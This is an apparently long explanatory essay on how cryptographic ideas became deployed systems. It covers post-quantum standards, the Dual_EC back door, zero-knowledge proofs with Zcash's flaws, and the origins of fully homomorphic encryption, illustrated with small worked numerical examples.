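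Oded Regev's learning-with-errors problem, from 2005, led to simpler schemes. In a small example, Alice's secret is the pair (3, 5), and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. She publishes equations about her secret that are slightly wrong. 4x + 7y should equal 1, but she publishes 2, and 2x + 9y should equal 5, but she publishes 4. An eavesdropper who solves these two equations in the usual way gets (10, 11), because each step of the solution magnifies the errors. Extra equations don't help, since each has its own error. The eavesdropper could test all 529 possible secrets here, but the version in today's browsers has 768 unknowns and a modulus of 3,329. Regev proved that an efficient way to solve random instances of the problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst cases of well-studied lattice problems.

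The same equations can carry a message. Suppose Alice also publishes 10x + y = 12, which happens to be exact. To send a 1, Bob adds this to her first equation, which gives 14x + 8y = 14, and then adds 11, about half of 23, to the right-hand side. He sends the coefficients 14 and 8 and the remainder of the total, 25, which is 2. Alice puts her secret into the left-hand side and gets 13. Subtracting 13 from 2 gives 12 after taking remainders, which is close to 11, so she reads a 1. A result close to 0 would have meant a 0.

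### What the paper leaves open

Two programmers working only from that description would probably write incompatible programs. One might store each number in two bytes while the other packed the numbers more tightly. They would also have to choose the size of the errors, which must be large enough to hide the secret but small enough for decryption to work. If the errors in Bob's chosen equations add up to 6, for example, Alice reads a 0 as a 1. A standard fixes the parameters and the format, and it usually comes with test vectors, which are sample inputs paired with the exact outputs that a correct program must produce.

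Regev's theorem doesn't supply the parameters, because the reduction is too loose to guarantee much at practical sizes. Designers choose them by estimating how many operations the best known attack would take. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) cites the estimate for the smallest version of Kyber, a scheme based on a more compact form of learning with errors. Kyber's designers estimated that an attack would take 2^151 basic operations. The target was 2^143, the number needed to guess a key for the standard cipher AES. They thought further analysis could move their figure by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, so their range extends down to 2^135, below the target.

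Even experts need a fixed specification to implement. Google turned on a draft version of Kyber by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024. The final standard came out that August with small changes that made it incompatible with the draft, so Google had to switch Chrome again, this time to the final version.

A standard also protects the buyer. A hospital's purchasing manager can't judge a lattice proof, but she can ask whether a product follows a numbered standard and has a certificate from an accredited laboratory. If the scheme later fails, she can point out that other buyers made the same choice. In *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024) found that vendors take part for three main reasons: to work with other firms' systems, to meet legal requirements and to have something to advertise.

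### The NIST competition

On 20 December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms*, which invited designers worldwide to submit schemes by 30 November 2017. According to PortSwigger's *Quest to find new quantum-resistant standards*, NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69 as complete and cut them to 26 after about a year of review. By July 2020 it had cut them to 15, according to Route Fifty's *NIST again narrows post-quantum encryption algorithm candidates* (2020).

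Anyone could attack the candidates, and researchers began at once. They forged signatures for WalnutDSA in under a second and recovered a secret from Edon-K in less than a minute. One attack on CFPKM ran faster than the designers' own software. Bernstein counted how many of the original 69 candidates had been broken by December 2023. He considered a scheme broken if the smallest version its designers proposed was known to be easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key.

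| Group | Schemes | Broken later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of these, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of these, passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Of the 69 original submissions, 21 were broken during the first round and 12 later, for a total of 33, or 48%. Bernstein counts merged submissions separately, so by his count NIST's shortlist of 26 contains 28 of the originals.

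NIST's choices failed at a higher rate than the schemes it passed over. That may not reflect badly on the selection, because attackers concentrate on candidates that might become standards, and a single paper accounts for four of the ten failures. Bernstein was also a competitor who helped design several submissions, including one that NIST turned down. His figures are still a useful measure of how often expert designs fail, though he warns that the true rate could be much higher because some attacks may not have been discovered yet.

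Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of NIST's finalists when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 how to recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. In July 2022 NIST chose four schemes to standardise and kept four others under study, including SIKE. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE's smallest version on a single processor core. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives the time as 62 minutes, while Bernstein quotes about ten minutes. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997. Cryptographers missed the weakness for eleven years, probably because few of them knew that part of geometry.

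Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. They combined it with ordinary elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, so an attacker would have had to break both.

NIST published three standards in August 2024, 28 years after Ajtai's theorem, 19 after Regev's paper and less than eight after its own call for proposals. ML-KEM, based on Kyber, handles key exchange, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA handle signatures. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup in case someone finds a flaw in lattice schemes.

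### Deployment by late 2026

Post-quantum key exchange then spread much faster than HTTPS had. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic reaching it used the new method, though IlSoftware.it's *Il tuo browser usa già crittografia post-quantum?* points out that Cloudflare's figures cover only its own network. The method spread quickly largely because only a few browser makers and network companies had to update their software, and most site owners didn't have to do anything. Akamai, a rival network, turned the method on by default for connections from browsers in August 2026 (Daffron 2026, *Future-Proofing the Internet*), but it is still opt-in for connections from Akamai to a customer's own server.

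Post-quantum signatures are further behind. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Replacing current signatures is also less urgent, because a quantum computer built in 2035 could decrypt a message recorded today but could not be used to impersonate a website today.

Governments have set deadlines to match. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* and FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* report the American deadlines, and Techzine reports the European one.

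| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Key exchange on their most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures on the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Full migration | 2035 |
| EU critical infrastructure | Quantum-resistant encryption | 2030 |
| Cloudflare | All its own systems | 2027 |

In October 2026 NIST published guidance on which systems federal agencies should move to post-quantum cryptography first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). That December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline to earlier than 2029, citing AI-accelerated research as one reason. These dates are plans, and the American government's earlier goal, set in 2022, was only to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

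### TLS 1.3

The IETF let researchers attack the design of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS, before it was final, though it did not run a competition. With earlier versions, the working group had published the protocol first and patched it after academics or criminals broke it. Two attacks from 2015, FREAK and Logjam, forced connections to use weak keys that SSL had included for foreign customers because of US export rules, even though the US had relaxed those rules more than a decade earlier.

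Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014 and went through 28 drafts. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in a program that searches automatically for attacks. They found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves late in a connection would let an attacker impersonate them, and the working group changed the design. The standard came out in August 2018, ten years after version 1.2. In an account cited by Fischer and colleagues, Kenny Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe credit better tools and more academic involvement. They think it might have been better still to agree on requirements and prove the design secure before releasing it.

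Early analysis missed a flaw that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found in 2019. In some set-ups, a machine that had shared a key with another in advance could be tricked into connecting to itself. But this arrangement was unusual, whereas the earlier attacks had affected ordinary websites.

Open drafting also let people with other aims take part. Near the end of the process, BITS, a group representing about 100 of the 150 largest American financial firms, asked the IETF to restore the old RSA key exchange. Banks used it to inspect their own traffic cheaply, but it does not provide forward secrecy, and the IETF left it out.

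### Dual_EC

NIST's worst failure came from a standard it published in 2006 for generating random numbers, which are needed to make encryption keys unpredictable. The standard approved four methods, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had designed.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number s, outputs sQ and uses sP as its next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person can multiply one output by d to get d × sQ = sP, the next secret, and then predict every later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to test about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

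The standard gave values for P and Q without explaining where they came from. Researchers showed in 2006 that the generator's output was slightly biased, and in August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. Schneier publicly advised against using the generator that November. The generator was far slower than the alternatives, so engineers had little reason to choose it on merit. NIST kept it in the standard anyway. Users could generate their own points, but products needed the official ones to get a government certificate.

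After the Snowden reports of September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and removed it from the standard over the next two years. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows d, but the design, the unexplained points and the payment make an innocent explanation hard to believe. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that someone had tampered with its firewall software, and outside researchers showed that the changes included replacing Q.

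Public review worked in this case, since outsiders found the problem within about a year. But NIST had no procedure that obliged it to act on their warnings, and it changed its position only six years later, after a leak. Meanwhile, the standard's official status reassured buyers and helped spread a generator that experts distrusted.

### What 21 experts told Fischer and colleagues

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 21 cryptography experts from universities, companies, non-profits and government, all with at least ten years' experience. The interviews had a median length of 84 minutes. The team began with three people from its own network and recruited the rest mostly through recommendations. From their accounts it pieced together five stages:

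1. Researchers develop an algorithm or protocol.
2. A standards body specifies it.
3. Specialists write secure software libraries.
4. Companies build the libraries into products.
5. People and organisations adopt and use the products.

No interviewee described the whole path, so Fischer and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. The path starts with a working design, which leaves out the years between a theorem and a usable scheme in a field like lattice cryptography.

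Many of the obstacles came from weak incentives. Universities and funders count papers, and one interviewee remarked that "practical impact does not get you papers at CRYPTO", the field's leading conference. Someone who spends three years attending standards meetings gets little academic credit for it. Companies also have little incentive to make a specification clearer, because doing so helps their competitors too.

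Interviewees also described theorists and engineers misunderstanding each other. One thought that only about half a dozen people could translate between the two groups. Others said there were more, but that large technology firms paid them well to do something else. Researchers publish sample code to support a paper, and manufacturers copy it into products without being able to check it. One interviewee had put a warning on a classroom exercise and still worried that someone would use it.

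When people adopt a standard, they often lose something they value. Encrypted email, for example, makes it harder to search old messages or recover a lost account. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study of 27 years of email at a large university, which found that people had encrypted only 0.06% of it, though standards had existed since the 1990s. A standard therefore isn't enough to bring a scheme into wide use if users have to do extra work.

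These findings show what experienced people think goes wrong, but not how many years each obstacle adds. The team sought out people who had got cryptography adopted, and such people may know less about the obstacles that stop a scheme altogether.

### Were the eight years worth it?

The strongest evidence for waiting is that researchers later broke 12 of the 48 schemes that survived the first round. If NIST had picked one of the 48 at random in January 2019, it would have had a one in four chance of choosing one of those 12. By Bernstein's figures, even the most demanding of the attacks takes only about 2^97 operations, far below the 2^143 target. The attacks on SIKE and Rainbow needed only an ordinary computer, and both schemes had been public for more than a decade.

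Kyber was submitted in 2017 and changed only modestly before it became a standard. The extra years gave its users confidence and a fixed specification, but they also let anyone recording traffic collect several more years of messages that a quantum computer might one day decrypt.

Combining old and new schemes avoids much of this trade-off. The SIKE experiment put nobody at risk, and Chrome's users had post-quantum protection four months before the standard. Bernstein recommends keeping the older layer even now. He argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that security often fails because of software bugs that aren't in the specification, so reviewing a standard can't find them. The older layer adds only 32 bytes in each direction to a key exchange that already needs more than a thousand.

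The cost of finding errors is also changing. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two rounds of a later NIST competition when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on it. One of the company's AI models had found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its claimed strength, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

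Finding attacks faster won't necessarily speed up the process. The same model took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Experts would have been quicker, but standards bodies depend on a small number of them. The later competition opened in 2022, and Mattsson (2026, *High-level comments on additional signature schemes*) expects no final standards from it until around 2030. He thinks that is too late to replace the old signatures in long-lived devices by 2035.

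## What turned zero-knowledge proofs from a 1985 definition into working infrastructure?

Zero-knowledge proofs reached users without a public competition like the one NIST ran for post-quantum schemes. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in October 2016, 31 years after zero-knowledge proofs were defined, using a two-year-old construction that no standards body had examined. For most of those 31 years, the proofs were too long or took too much computation to produce, and few people outside cryptography had a use for them.

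### The 1985 definition

To convince somebody that a map has a route through every town exactly once, you would normally show them the route, and then they know it too. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, defined a kind of proof that avoids this. A verifier puts random questions to a prover, and the conversation has to meet three conditions:

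- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, whatever she does, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything he sees in the conversation by himself, so he learns only that the statement is true.

Suppose Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, since 100 is 77 + 23. She and Bob repeat these steps, with a new random number each time:

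1. Alice picks a random number, say 6, and sends Bob its square, 36.
2. Bob tosses a coin and tells her the result.
3. On heads, Alice sends the 6, and Bob checks that its square is 36. On tails, she sends 6 × 10 = 60, and Bob checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 58.

If Alice is bluffing, she can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. To prepare for tails, she picks her final answer first, say 5, and works backwards to an opening message of 58, because 58 × 23 leaves a remainder of 25. If the coin then comes up heads, she needs a square root of 58 and doesn't have one. Anyone who could answer both calls would know 6 and 60, and could divide 60 by 6 to get the secret. A bluffer therefore passes each round at most half the time, and her chance of passing 20 rounds is at most one in 1,048,576.

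Bob learns nothing because he can work backwards too. He can choose a toss and an answer, then calculate the opening message that fits, so he can invent rounds that look exactly like real ones. He could find the 10 by trial when the modulus is 77, but when the modulus is hundreds of digits long, finding the square root is as hard as factoring the modulus.

### Proofs for any checkable claim

The first zero-knowledge proofs concerned particular questions about numbers. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is the class of problems, such as large Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are quick to check.

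Their method uses a network of points that Alice can colour with three colours so that no two linked points match. She shuffles the colours, encrypts the colour of each point and sends Bob the results. Bob picks one link, Alice reveals the colours at its two ends, and he checks that they differ. She reshuffles the colours before each round, so Bob learns nothing about her colouring from seeing a red and a blue. Any NP problem can be translated into a colouring problem, so the method works for all of them.

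The colouring proof needed many rounds. If the network has 1,000 links and a cheat's colouring fails on only one, she has a 99.9% chance of passing each round, and Bob needs about 14,000 rounds to reduce her chance of escaping detection to one in a million. The same year, *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) gave a method with a 50% chance of catching a cheat per round, but Alice still had to encrypt a description of the whole problem in every round.

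### Removing the conversation

Bob could have invented the record, so it convinces nobody else. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that Alice prepare the opening messages for all the rounds at once, feed them into a hash function (which scrambles any input into a short, unpredictable fingerprint) and use the output bits as the coin tosses. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check her answers.

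Twenty rounds are no longer enough, because a cheat can guess all 20 tosses, compute the hash and start again if she guessed wrong. A laptop can make a million attempts in seconds, so designers aim for something like 128 rounds, or the equivalent.

Digital signatures were the application that spread early, because the proof they require is simple. A signature can be a non-interactive proof that the signer knows the secret exponent behind a public key, with the message included in the hash. Claus Schnorr published such a scheme in 1989, and schemes derived from it now protect many ordinary internet connections. Proofs of more complicated statements remained too large for practical use.

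### Short proofs

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way to shorten the proof of a long computation. He used probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written so that errors show up almost everywhere and a verifier who reads a few random places will probably find one. Alice writes out this long proof, hashes it in pieces and then hashes the hashes until she has a single fingerprint, which she sends to Bob. He names a few places, and she sends those pieces with the hashes that tie them to the fingerprint. In 1994 Silvio Micali applied the Fiat-Shamir method to this, so Bob no longer had to send anything.

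By 1994, researchers knew how to construct short, non-interactive proofs of any computation. But the rewritten proofs were so large that no computer could produce one for a useful computation. A practical version took about twenty years and used a different approach.

### Polynomials and pairings

The newer proofs use the fact behind Reed-Solomon codes, that two different polynomials can agree in only a limited number of places. Suppose Alice wants to prove that she knows a number whose fourth power is 81. Her number is 3, and the computation takes two multiplications, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. She finds polynomials that give the left-hand inputs (A), the right-hand inputs (B) and the outputs (C) of the first multiplication at t = 1 and of the second at t = 2:

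A(t) = B(t) = 6t − 3 and C(t) = 72t − 63.

If both multiplications are right, A(t)B(t) − C(t) is zero at t = 1 and t = 2, so it must be a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). Here it equals 36(t − 1)(t − 2). If Alice had tried to pass off 2 as her number, claiming that 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 4 = 81, the difference would have been −65 at t = 2, so it could not be a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2).

Bob tests the equation at a single random value of t. For a computation with a million multiplications, a false equation holds for fewer than two million of the roughly 10^76 possible values. Further consistency checks force Alice to carry the output of one multiplication, like the 9 here, into the next.

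Alice must not know the value of t, because she could then invent polynomials that agree only there. So in a step called the trusted setup, somebody picks t in advance, publishes its powers in disguised form, as exponents, and destroys t. Alice can evaluate her polynomials on the disguised powers, and an operation on elliptic curves called a pairing lets Bob check one multiplication between disguised values.

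In 2010 Jens Groth used pairings to get proofs of constant size, but his public parameters grew with the square of the size of the computation. In 2013 Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova published a polynomial encoding that made the parameters grow only in proportion to that size. Parno and colleagues then built Pinocchio, a working system whose proofs were 288 bytes long for any computation and took about 10 milliseconds to check.

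Making the proofs was still slow. A private Zcash payment in 2016 carried a 296-byte proof that took a desktop computer about 40 seconds and more than three gigabytes of memory to produce. In October 2018 Zcash switched to a scheme Groth published in 2016, whose proofs consist of three curve points, or 192 bytes on Zcash's curve. Proving time fell to a few seconds and memory to about 40 megabytes, partly because Zcash's engineers had also redesigned the computation to be proved.

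### Why cryptocurrency was the first large customer

A bank can check whether a payment is valid by looking at the account. In a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, thousands of strangers check each payment, so the amounts are public. A payment that hides its amount has to carry evidence that nobody created money. Moriyama (2026), in *「本当のゼロトラスト」を支える基盤となるゼロ知識証明*, points out that a conversation with every checker is impossible. The evidence also has to be small, because space in each block is limited and fees depend on size. Short non-interactive proofs fit these needs almost exactly.

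Cryptocurrency also brought billions of dollars into research on these proofs, according to *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape*, a chapter of an online textbook. The chapter says the proofs succeeded early partly because the prover computes on unencrypted data and does the slow cryptography afterwards, whereas computing on encrypted data makes every operation slow. The researchers who wrote the 2014 construction that Zcash used were among Zcash's founding scientists, so they had more to gain from deployment than the academics whom Fischer and colleagues' interviewees described.

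I think this demand explains the speed after 2013 much better than the wait before it. Groth's 2010 paper and Pinocchio were developed independently of Zcash, and Pinocchio was mainly meant to let customers check work done by cloud computers. But a lack of demand did delay the adoption of related ideas. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical scheme for anonymous credentials, which let people prove facts about themselves without being tracked. IBM built software for it, but hardly anyone adopted it.

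The second large use, from about 2020, was on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments. Normally every Ethereum node repeats every transaction. In a proof-based rollup, an operator runs thousands of transactions elsewhere and posts a single proof that the results are right. These systems need the proofs to be short and sound, but they mostly don't hide anything, so the zero-knowledge property often goes unused.

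### Proving cost in 2025 and 2026

The next goal was to prove whole Ethereum blocks as fast as the network produces them, one every 12 seconds. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit that funds development, required proofs to stay under 300 kibibytes, avoid trusted setups and take about 2^128 operations to forge, although 2^100 would do for the first months. In December the Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and that cost had fallen by a factor of 45. On the target hardware, the systems proved 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds.

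CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* gives a hardware budget of 10 kilowatts and under $100,000, and notes that the benchmarks were run outside the network. Ethereum's nodes were still re-running the transactions themselves.

Many of these systems also reached their security targets only by assuming unproved conjectures about Reed-Solomon codes. The newer proofs use these codes to spread errors out so that a few random checks catch them. In late 2025 mathematicians disproved the most optimistic version of these conjectures. This reduced some systems' claimed safety margins but did not produce a practical attack. The foundation then made provable security the priority for 2026.

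### Age and identity checks

Outside cryptocurrency, identity checks are the use closest to the general public. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These wallets let people show some fields of an ID and hide others, but they still leak information. techUK's *One Fact, Not Your Whole ID* gives the example of a woman who must prove to a car rental company that she is at least 24. The issuer's signature is the same each time she uses the credential, so two companies can compare records and recognise her. The signature also reveals who issued her ID, and unless the issuer prepared an answer for that age, the company sees her full date of birth. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the signature, the issuer and the birth date by showing only that she holds some validly signed credential with an early enough date. The program built for the article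 could not yet compare ages and could only check for exact values.

Denmark's digital wallet launched in June 2026 with zero-knowledge proofs of age, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity*. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* (2026) reports that the Commission's own age-checking app had zero-knowledge proofs ready on Android in April, but that iPhone users were to get batches of single-use tokens.

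It is less certain that wallets will use zero-knowledge proofs by default. EU law says that nobody should be able to track people through their wallets, but it doesn't require the proofs that would prevent tracking. The cryptographers interviewed by Desmarais in *Europe’s Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended* disagree about whether to launch without them. Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University warns that websites allowed to insist on the traditional check can push users back to that weaker method. Better proofs also don't resolve the objection of 438 security and privacy researchers to large-scale age checks, described by van Gend (2026) in *Europe’s Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality*. The researchers called it dangerous to introduce such checks without understanding how different designs would affect privacy, equality and freedom.

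### The trusted setup and the 2019 disclosure

A trusted setup produces a secret value, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs, which in Zcash means creating counterfeit coins. In 2016, Zcash therefore split the setup among six people, including Edward Snowden under the pseudonym "John Dobbertin". No one could reconstruct the secret as long as at least one of them destroyed their share.

The ceremony went well but followed a flawed procedure. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed that the 2014 paper's setup procedure produced extra values that no honest prover needed. These values let a cheating prover bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The software omitted them from the files users received, but the public record of the ceremony contained them.

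The Electric Coin Company (2019), the renamed Zcash firm, traced the error to a missing proof. The 2014 construction was a faster variant of Pinocchio, and its designers had relied on Pinocchio's similar design and security proof instead of proving the variant secure. Parno had pointed out the missing proof in 2015, when he found a different mistake in the paper. Zcash's team then tried to write a proof of its own and still missed the flaw.

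The company deleted the ceremony record, claimed the deletion was accidental, and told only four people about the flaw until the October 2018 upgrade removed it. It disclosed the problem in February 2019 and said it had found no sign of counterfeiting. The company was judging its own product, but its claim is more plausible because the flaw was hard to find and few people had downloaded the record.

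Pairing-based proofs also depend on a hardness assumption that a large quantum computer would break. In November 2026 a Zcash engineering team urged users to move their coins out of the private pool that still used Groth's scheme, citing an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rumours about factoring. But the team called a practical break "highly speculative", according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026).

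### Errors in the circuit

A circuit is the list of equations that a valid computation must satisfy, and the proof covers only those equations. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, but writes only the rule 17 = 5 × quotient + remainder. A cheat can then claim a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 12, because no rule requires the remainder to be below 5. *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in short-proof systems, found that missing rules of this kind were the most common fault in circuits.

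Zcash's Orchard pool had a flaw in its proof circuit for four years. The pool opened in May 2022 and used a newer proof system with no trusted setup. In May 2026 security researcher Taylor Hornby, reviewing the circuit with an AI model released the day before, found a multiplication step that accepted false inputs. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that his test attack created unlimited fake coins without detection. The pool held more than 4.5 million coins, over a fifth of all that can ever exist, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026). Developers froze the pool on 2 June and repaired it the next day.

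Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, since leading cryptographers had missed it for years, but nobody can check because the pool is private. Zcash opened a replacement pool in July and began counting the coins withdrawn from the old one. If people try to withdraw more coins than went in, the excess must be counterfeit. This protects the total supply, but if a forger withdrew counterfeit coins early, the last honest owners to withdraw would get nothing.

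The repair also led to a stronger check, in which the audit firm zkSecurity formally verified the whole Orchard circuit in the proof assistant Lean. But the firm had only a week for the full review and warned that it had not covered every component evenly.

### The Fiat-Shamir step

Removing the conversation between prover and verifier created two kinds of weakness. The first is a programming mistake about what to hash. In a Schnorr-style proof, the verifier checks one equation linking the opening message, the challenge, the answer and the public key. If the challenge is a hash of the opening message alone, a cheat can choose the message, compute the challenge, pick any answer and then solve for a public key that fits. The result is a valid proof that she knows a secret she doesn't have. Including the public key in the hash prevents this. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed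 related mistakes in code from seven organisations, including ING Bank. Its *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) traces some of them to the paper that introduced one of the proof systems, which had recommended an insecure hash.

The second weakness is in the security argument, which usually treats the hash as a perfectly random function that no program could compute. Real hash functions are programs, so the computation being proved can run the hash itself and react to the challenge before the verifier computes it. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai used this kind of gap to build an artificial protocol that is secure when interactive but insecure with any real hash function.

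In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov extended the problem to a standard protocol that engineers already used in proof systems. For any program, they could write a second one that gives the same outputs, and produce an accepted proof that the second program gives whatever output they chose. The attacker has to control how the program is written, so the method doesn't forge payments in a system whose circuit is fixed and honestly designed. The attack matters more where users can supply their own programs. One defence is a hash function that takes more steps to compute than the system allows in any program it proves.

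## Why is fully homomorphic encryption still costly after it was shown to be possible?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute any function on data it cannot read. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, FHE adds cryptographic work to every step of the computation. Three MIT researchers asked in 1978 whether such encryption could exist, and Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, showed in 2009 that it could. Researchers have since made it far faster, but most programs would still run thousands of times slower under FHE than without it.

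### The 1978 question

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented computer but does not trust the programmers who run it. If the company encrypts the records, the computer can store them but can't calculate the average loan. The company could buy its own computer, retrieve the records and decrypt them at its office, or persuade the computer's owner to build a sealed section into the processor. The fourth option was a kind of encryption that would let the computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce the encrypted answer.

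RSA already did this for multiplication. With the toy key used earlier (modulus 527, exponent 7), the message 2 encrypts to 128 and 3 encrypts to 79. Multiplying 128 by 79 and dividing by 527 leaves a remainder of 99, which is the encryption of 6. General computation also needs addition. With both operations, a server can do anything a computer does to bits, because x × y gives AND, and 1 + x gives NOT if the server keeps only whether the result is odd or even.

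When Rivest presented his sample schemes at a workshop, he said, "I do not consider any of them very satisfactory". In *On Privacy Homomorphisms* (1987), Brickell and Yacobi broke the four schemes that supported addition, and they needed only encrypted data to break two of them.

Rivest and colleagues also found an apparently severe limit. Suppose the loan company wants to know how many loans exceed $5,000. If the computer can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger, it can find the amount of any loan below a million dollars in about 20 comparisons, halving the range each time. Gentry's scheme avoids this by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted. The computer can't tell which loans exceed $5,000, so it can't skip any work on the others.

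### Hiding a bit under noise

Gentry's original scheme used lattices. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains a later version that uses only whole numbers. Alice's secret key is an odd number, say 1001. To encrypt a bit, she computes

secret × random multiplier + 2 × noise + bit.

With multiplier 7, noise 5 and bit 1, this gives 7007 + 10 + 1 = 7018. To decrypt, she divides by 1001 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the bit was 1. Everyone else sees only numbers that lie near multiples of an unknown number. Euclid's method for common divisors would reveal the key immediately if there were no noise, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the key when noise is added and the numbers are large enough.

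Alice encrypts a second 1 with multiplier 4 and noise 3, which gives 4011 and a remainder of 7. A server without the key can now combine the two:

- Adding them gives 11,029, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is even, so Alice reads 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1.
- Multiplying them gives 28,149,198, which leaves a remainder of 77, or 11 × 7. That is odd, so she reads 1, which is 1 × 1.

Then the server multiplies the product by a third encrypted 1, the number 9024, whose remainder is 15. The new remainder should be 77 × 15 = 1155, but that is larger than the key, so dividing by 1001 leaves 154 instead. Because 154 is even, Alice reads 0, when the right answer is 1.

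A longer key leaves more room for noise. For a scheme that would take about 2^128 operations to break, Gentry's example settings use 128 bits of fresh noise and a key of about 16,000 bits, which is enough to multiply roughly a hundred ciphertexts together. The random multiplier must be far longer than the key to keep the key hidden, so a single encrypted bit would take up about four gigabytes.

### Refreshing a ciphertext

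Gentry, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, removed the limit by treating decryption as one more computation that the server can perform on encrypted data. He called the method bootstrapping:

1. Alice publishes the bits of her secret key in encrypted form.
2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the server runs the decryption procedure on it, using the encrypted key bits in place of the real ones.
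3. The output is Alice's bit, which is still encrypted because the key was.

Decryption discards the old noise, so the new ciphertext contains only the noise that step 2 added. A key as small as 1001 could not support a refresh, but suppose it could, and that each refresh left a remainder of about 21. The server could refresh the product, whose remainder is 77, and then multiply it by 9024. If the refreshed remainder were 21, the new remainder would be 21 × 15 = 315, which is odd, so Alice would correctly read 1.

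Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure and then do at least one more addition or multiplication. The whole-number scheme falls short because dividing by a 16,000-bit key involves products of thousands of encrypted bits, and the scheme can handle products of only about a hundred. Gentry therefore had Alice publish a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to 1 divided by the key. The server multiplies the ciphertext by every number on the list beforehand, so the decryption step only has to add up the results for those few numbers.

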